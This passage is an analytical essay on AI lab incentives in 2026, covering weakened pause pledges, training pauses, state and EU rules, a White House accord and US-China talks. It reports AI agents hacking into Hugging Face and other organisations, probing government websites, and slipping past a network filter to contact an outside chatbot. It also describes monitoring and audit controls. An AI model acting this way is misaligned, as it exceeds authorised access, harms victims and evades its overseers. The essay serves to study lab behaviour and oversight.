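The new condition is also hard to meet. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead, so every other company would be free to continue. If the leading companies were level, none would have to stop, even though Armstrong and colleagues expect the most danger in a close race.

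The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four made their promises depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers want Anthropic to reverse its change.

Anthropic replaced the promise with public roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on risk. These help outsiders see when the company is taking a risk, but unlike the promise, they do not oblige it to stop.

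### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, both companies stopped some of their work. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

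Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in a post at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 engineers to work on these problems. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, the total is $150 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's compute spending at the time. Anthropic probably gave up more by losing what those engineers would otherwise have built.

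On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

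These pauses show that a leading lab can stop valuable work at short notice, even with rivals close behind, but not that it would stop for long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run.

### Why the labs stopped

A company might pause because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or regulators, or because it is worried about its own models. After a public break-in, it has all four reasons to pause.

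Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about its reputation. After a public break-in, a company that cares mainly about safety might have a 90% chance of pausing, and one that cares mainly about its reputation an 80% chance. Seeing a pause should raise the observer's estimate that safety is the main motive only from 50% to 53%. If nobody outside the company knew about the problem, the chances might be 60% and 10%, and a pause should raise the estimate from 50% to 86%.

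OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closest to the second case, because the company found the fault in its own tests and a newspaper broke the news. But a US senator had already opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating several labs. By then, another break-in would have been much more damaging to OpenAI, whatever its managers thought about safety.

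Liability is a more plausible motive here than for most AI risks. Hugging Face is a single victim that knows who attacked it, and courts already handle damage to computer systems. Suing over a small increase in the chance of a global catastrophe would be harder.

A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the attack caused OpenAI's August pause. The pause followed the attack, but on 7 August OpenAI had also said it could not rule out that Astra had reached a critical level of cyber capability, OpenAI's highest risk category. Either event might have been enough to cause a pause, and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if only one had happened.

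| Conduct | Best-supported explanation | What the record can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives its alignment team far less compute than promised | Other teams wanted the chips, and there was no penalty | Whether OpenAI meant to deliver later |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Competition, by its own account | Whether it would pause if its rivals had to |
| Both companies pause work after break-ins | Avoiding another break-in, which all four motives favour | Whether they would have paused if the break-ins had stayed secret |
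| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers | The same | How long they will stay, and what they gave up |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Concern about the model's behaviour, or about the consequences of releasing it | How much the investigations mattered |

In all the recent cases, the models had done something their developers could see. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about what a lab would do if its researchers merely suspected that a well-behaved model had dangerous goals.

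### Opening up alone, slowing down together

In a July 2026 open letter, employees of AI companies called for the industry to pace its development. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes placing outside evaluators inside labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment. A few days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

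The employees' letter may have influenced Amodei, but the break-ins had also become public by then, so the timing is only weak evidence that it did. Employees have some power over a lab because it needs them to keep up with its rivals, but they can lose a lot by speaking out. Kahn reports that OpenAI once made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said the company had never used the clause and was changing its paperwork.

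Companies acting alone seem much more willing to accept inspection than to slow down. An evaluator costs little and doesn't let a rival get ahead, whereas slowing down might. We would expect this if competition for the prize drives much of the race, as it does in Gan's model. Evaluators could still make a later agreement easier to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

But the companies' promises are easy to exaggerate. The value of the pledge depends on what evaluators may see, whom they may tell, and whether the company can dismiss them. For example, an evaluator who could see every model but had to keep quiet about them would reassure nobody outside the company.

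### Duties to disclose and duties to invest

Lawmakers have mostly required developers to disclose how they address risk, without setting a minimum amount of safety work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

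The $1 million fine is about what Anthropic spent on compute every half hour in the first half of 2026. It could hardly deter a company by itself, though the bad publicity might.

The California law requires a company to follow its own framework, so the state can enforce what was a voluntary promise. But enforcement also gives the company a reason to promise less, and the law lets it weaken its framework as long as it publishes and explains the change. If a company expects that in a year it will break a pledge to pause, it would do better to remove the pledge now.

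New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law sets a minimum budget for alignment, so a developer that spent 1% of its compute on safety and described this accurately could comply with both.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone under these powers yet.

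A company with a turnover of $60 billion would face a maximum EU fine of $1.8 billion. If skipping a safety measure let it release a model a month earlier and earn an extra $1 billion, even the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of having to pay was above about 56%. An order to withdraw the model would be a much stronger deterrent, since it would also take away the extra income.

A duty to reduce risk can lead developers to invest, but only in measures that regulators accept as adequate. If regulators accept a filter that blocks dangerous requests, developers have no legal reason to check whether the underlying model is deceiving them. Disclosure has a similar limit, because companies can report only what they have looked for.

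### Public money for alignment

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers alignment researchers outside the labs grants of up to £1 million per project. Its fund is about £27 million, including some money from OpenAI. The total is about a tenth of what Anthropic may have spent on safety compute in six months.

Small grants can still matter, because they pay people whose careers don't depend on a product. But they barely change a lab's incentives, because the lab would still lose time and compute by using the resulting methods.

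| Measure | What it pays for or punishes | Money at stake | Does it require alignment spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Punishes failure to assess, reduce and report serious risks | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Only as far as reducing the risks requires it |
| California's law | Punishes missing or broken frameworks and unreported incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
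| New York's law, from 2027 | Punishes similar failures, with faster reporting | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| UK Alignment Project | Pays for outside research | About £27 million in total | No, but it funds such work |
| White House Accord | Neither pays nor punishes | None | No |

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page AI Responsibility Accord on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls, and an independent board committee oversees the results.

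Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Gan adds that companies don't have to publish their audit results. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, and outsiders would struggle to tell. The Accord also doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it leaves the race unchanged.

The Accord could still affect companies' conduct in two ways. Its text raises the possibility of turning the four steps into law, which gives companies a reason to set up systems they may later need. A company that falsely claimed to comply might also break existing laws against misleading customers or investors. Neither effect gives companies a reason to go beyond the four steps.

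Concern for their reputations probably helped persuade the companies to sign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The companies also had little to lose by signing, and staying away from a White House ceremony might have hurt them.

The government has had more effect with direct requests. By 12 June 2026 it had blocked Anthropic, on national security grounds, from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners. NDTV reports that the government lifted the ban on 30 June. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

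Both labs complied within days or weeks, without being fined. A request that can reach every American lab also lessens each lab's fear that a rival will gain if it delays. But these measures restricted only who could use finished models. Labs could still train the next model and use it internally, and much of the danger in a race would come from those activities.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

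The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

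The incident channel addresses a problem seen in RAND's war games, in which players reacted very differently to a cyberattack depending on whom they blamed. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese company, the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the US government could use the channel to tell China before China decided it was under attack, though China would still have to believe the message.

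Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American labs had to keep their technological lead. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports the Chinese account, in which Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

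BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" but gives no terms. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough. None of these accounts mentions data centre transparency, chip declarations or inspections.

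The promise about military decisions would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but a weapon that requires human approval today may need only a software change to act without it. So the promise does little to reduce either side's fear that the other is cheating.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's remote use of advanced chips in other countries, and China objected. Whatever its effect on the American lead, the rule makes chips in China, including smuggled ones, more valuable to Chinese companies. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. An agreement to share even basic information about large data centres would be the first sign that their talks had begun to deal with hidden compute.
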